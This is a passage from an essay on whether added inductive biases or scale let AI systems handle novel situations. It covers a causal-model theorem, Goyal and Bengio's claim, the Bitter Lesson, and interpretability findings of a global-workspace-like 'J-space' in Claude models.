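If a driver who always makes the best choice switches to the tunnel when q reaches 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p, the chance of a jam, must be 0.2. We can then close the nearby motorway and repeat the test. If she now switches when q is about 0.167, the chance of a jam has risen to 0.4. Her choices show that closing the motorway raises the chance of a jam on the bridge, and by how much. She must have this information in some form to switch at the right point each time.

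The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent responds optimally to interventions on every relevant variable, including random mixtures of them. A second version of the theorem allows small mistakes, and the model that can be recovered becomes less accurate as the mistakes grow.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the other variables that determine its reward. The driver's choice of route, for example, doesn't cause the jam.
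- Different conditions call for different decisions. If the tunnel were always faster, her choices would reveal nothing about jams.
- The result holds for almost all environments, because in a few special cases different effects cancel out exactly.

The theorem covers only variables that affect the reward, and it allows the agent to know which change has occurred or to adapt to it first, so it doesn't imply that a causal model lets an agent recognise a new country. It also doesn't require a separate causal module. The knowledge could be spread across a neural network, as long as the network's decisions reflect it. The theorem applies to agents that do well under a very wide range of changes, so good results on a few changed-rule tasks don't show that a system has a full causal model.

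### Matching the methods to the cases

The table shows how well each approach suits the kinds of zero-probability case described at the start.

| What is new | Built-in structure | Broader training | Learning during the task | Editable model of causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A combination of known parts | Works if the parts combine as the designer assumed | Works if the parts vary enough in training | Works, but needs examples or instructions | Works if the rules cover how the parts interact |
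| The value of a hidden variable | Limits how much has to change | Works if training includes similar values and a cue | Works once there is evidence of the value | Works if the model contains the variable |
| A law or rule | Helps to keep the other rules intact | Works only for the sorts of change included | Works if the system can observe the change or read about it | Works if the learner knows which rule to edit |
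| An element that known parts can't express | Doesn't supply it | Works only by including it in advance | Possible with enough examples or practice | Has to be extended first |

The approaches can also work together. A driver who reads that people in Britain drive on the left learns a new rule during the task, but she can use it only because broad experience has taught her what roads are and she can work out what else the rule affects.

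### The claim about data and compute

Goyal and Bengio wrote that larger datasets and more computing power are "important but insufficient without additional inductive biases". Their paper first appeared in 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3, and a revision that cites work from 2022 still contains this wording. Language models have improved a lot since then, so we can compare the claim with what happened.

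One argument against building researchers' knowledge into a learning system comes from the history of the field. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly overtaken systems with such built-in knowledge, for example in chess and speech recognition. Goyal and Bengio cite this essay in their conclusion, where they grant that scaling up networks may also help close the gap with people.

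They also describe inductive biases as "training data in disguise". If so, enough data of the right kind might replace a bias. They acknowledge that a good bias may help less as the dataset grows, and that the flaws of an imperfect one show most with large datasets.

Leading language models are still fairly general transformers, without the specialised modules of *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*. But they have become much better at unfamiliar tasks, as the steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 shows. Training may have produced some of the structure that Goyal and Bengio wanted to build in.

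### A workspace that nobody built in

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report that Anthropic's Claude models have internal representations that work somewhat like a global workspace. To find these representations, they measured how a small change in the network's activity at a given layer would affect the words it produced, then or later, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts. This gives, for any pattern of activity, a list of words the pattern tends to make the model say, whether or not it says them on that occasion. They call this set of representations the *J-space*.

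According to Dehaene and Naccache, the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activity at any layer. It often holds around 25 words at once, but many overlap in meaning, and further analysis suggests they express only about six distinct ideas.

Changing these representations changes the model's reasoning. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes an example in which the model had to say how many legs an animal has. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. Several rules could therefore use the same information, as the workspace theory predicts.

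More automatic abilities didn't depend on the J-space in this way. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage, it said the passage was in French but kept writing in Spanish. With the J-space suppressed, it could still write fluently and answer simple factual questions, but it struggled with summaries, rhymes and multi-step reasoning.

In one experiment, the model read a passage that implied a country without naming it, for example by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and then had to name either that country or a different one. When the researchers removed the idea of the country from the early layers of the workspace, the model could still name the country about as well as before, but it failed roughly five times as often when it had to name a different one. It needed the workspace to suppress the obvious answer, much as a visiting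 driver needs to think about keeping left.

These findings weaken the argument that designers have to build in a workspace, because nobody designed this one. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that it emerged because it is useful for flexible planning. But the findings don't show that scale alone produces a workspace. A transformer already has attention, and each layer reads from and writes to a shared store of information, which makes broadcasting easy. It also learns from text in which people explain their deliberate reasoning, so it may pick up some of its structure.

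The J-space also doesn't reproduce the whole theory. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a transformer has no clearly separate input processors, and that the broadcasting happens within a single pass through the network instead of through repeated loops. In the brain, information seems to enter the workspace suddenly once it passes a threshold, and it isn't clear whether the J-space works the same way. Their method also finds only concepts that match a single token, so its picture is incomplete.

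For zero-probability cases, the most important gap is between flexible reasoning and reasoning about something new. Swapping France and China shows that the model can apply familiar rules to a different input. But both countries' capitals appear many times in its training data, so the swap doesn't show that it could work out the consequences of an unfamiliar law of physics. A workspace might be necessary for that but not sufficient.

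The evidence is also recent and comes from the company that makes the model. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* says the company invited comments from Dehaene and Naccache, among others. They suggested new experiments and called the finding a landmark, but they also helped develop the theory it supports. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* objects that experiments on language models are very hard to control, and that the paper seems unlikely ever to go through peer review. Much of the criticism concerns consciousness and isn't relevant here, but the point about controls is. The swaps are stronger evidence than the lists of words because they change what the model does.

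### What is left of the claim

The best argument for Goyal and Bengio's view is that the limits of the French driving video apply to networks of any size. Kang and colleagues' models of moving balls ran into the same limits, and in 2026 Ousherovitch and Wang still described failures of this kind as a problem for large models. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, got a transformer to represent Newtonian forces by changing its inductive bias.

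People also learn from far less data than large language models do. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on small datasets, estimate that children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Large language models train on trillions, at least ten thousand times as many. If inductive biases can take the place of training data, this gap suggests that people have some very useful ones, although they also learn by seeing, touching and acting.

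Today's progress comes from more than scale. Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer, which makes the models work more like system 2, one step at a time and mostly in words. The results of the network's last layers reach the next step only through the chosen token, which carries at most about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. This is not a strict bottleneck, because later steps can also use the earlier layers' activity directly. Many large models also activate only a few of their modules for each token, though mainly to save computing power. The gains on ARC-AGI-3 depended partly on better use of memory.

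Whether the claim was right depends on what counts as an additional inductive bias. If it means specialised modules like those of *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, the claim has held up poorly, because models without them have improved a great deal. If it also includes attention, training to reason step by step and ways of managing memory, the claim fits what happened much better, but on that reading almost any successful change to a model would confirm it. Goyal and Bengio cite the transformer as an example of a useful bias.

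The narrower claim, that more data from the same distribution isn't enough, is much safer. It doesn't rule out success through scale, since larger collections of text usually bring more variety. To find out how much the extra structure contributes, researchers would have to train two large models on the same data with the same computing power, and add the structure to only one. Small experiments can do this, but companies usually change the data, the model and the training method all at once.
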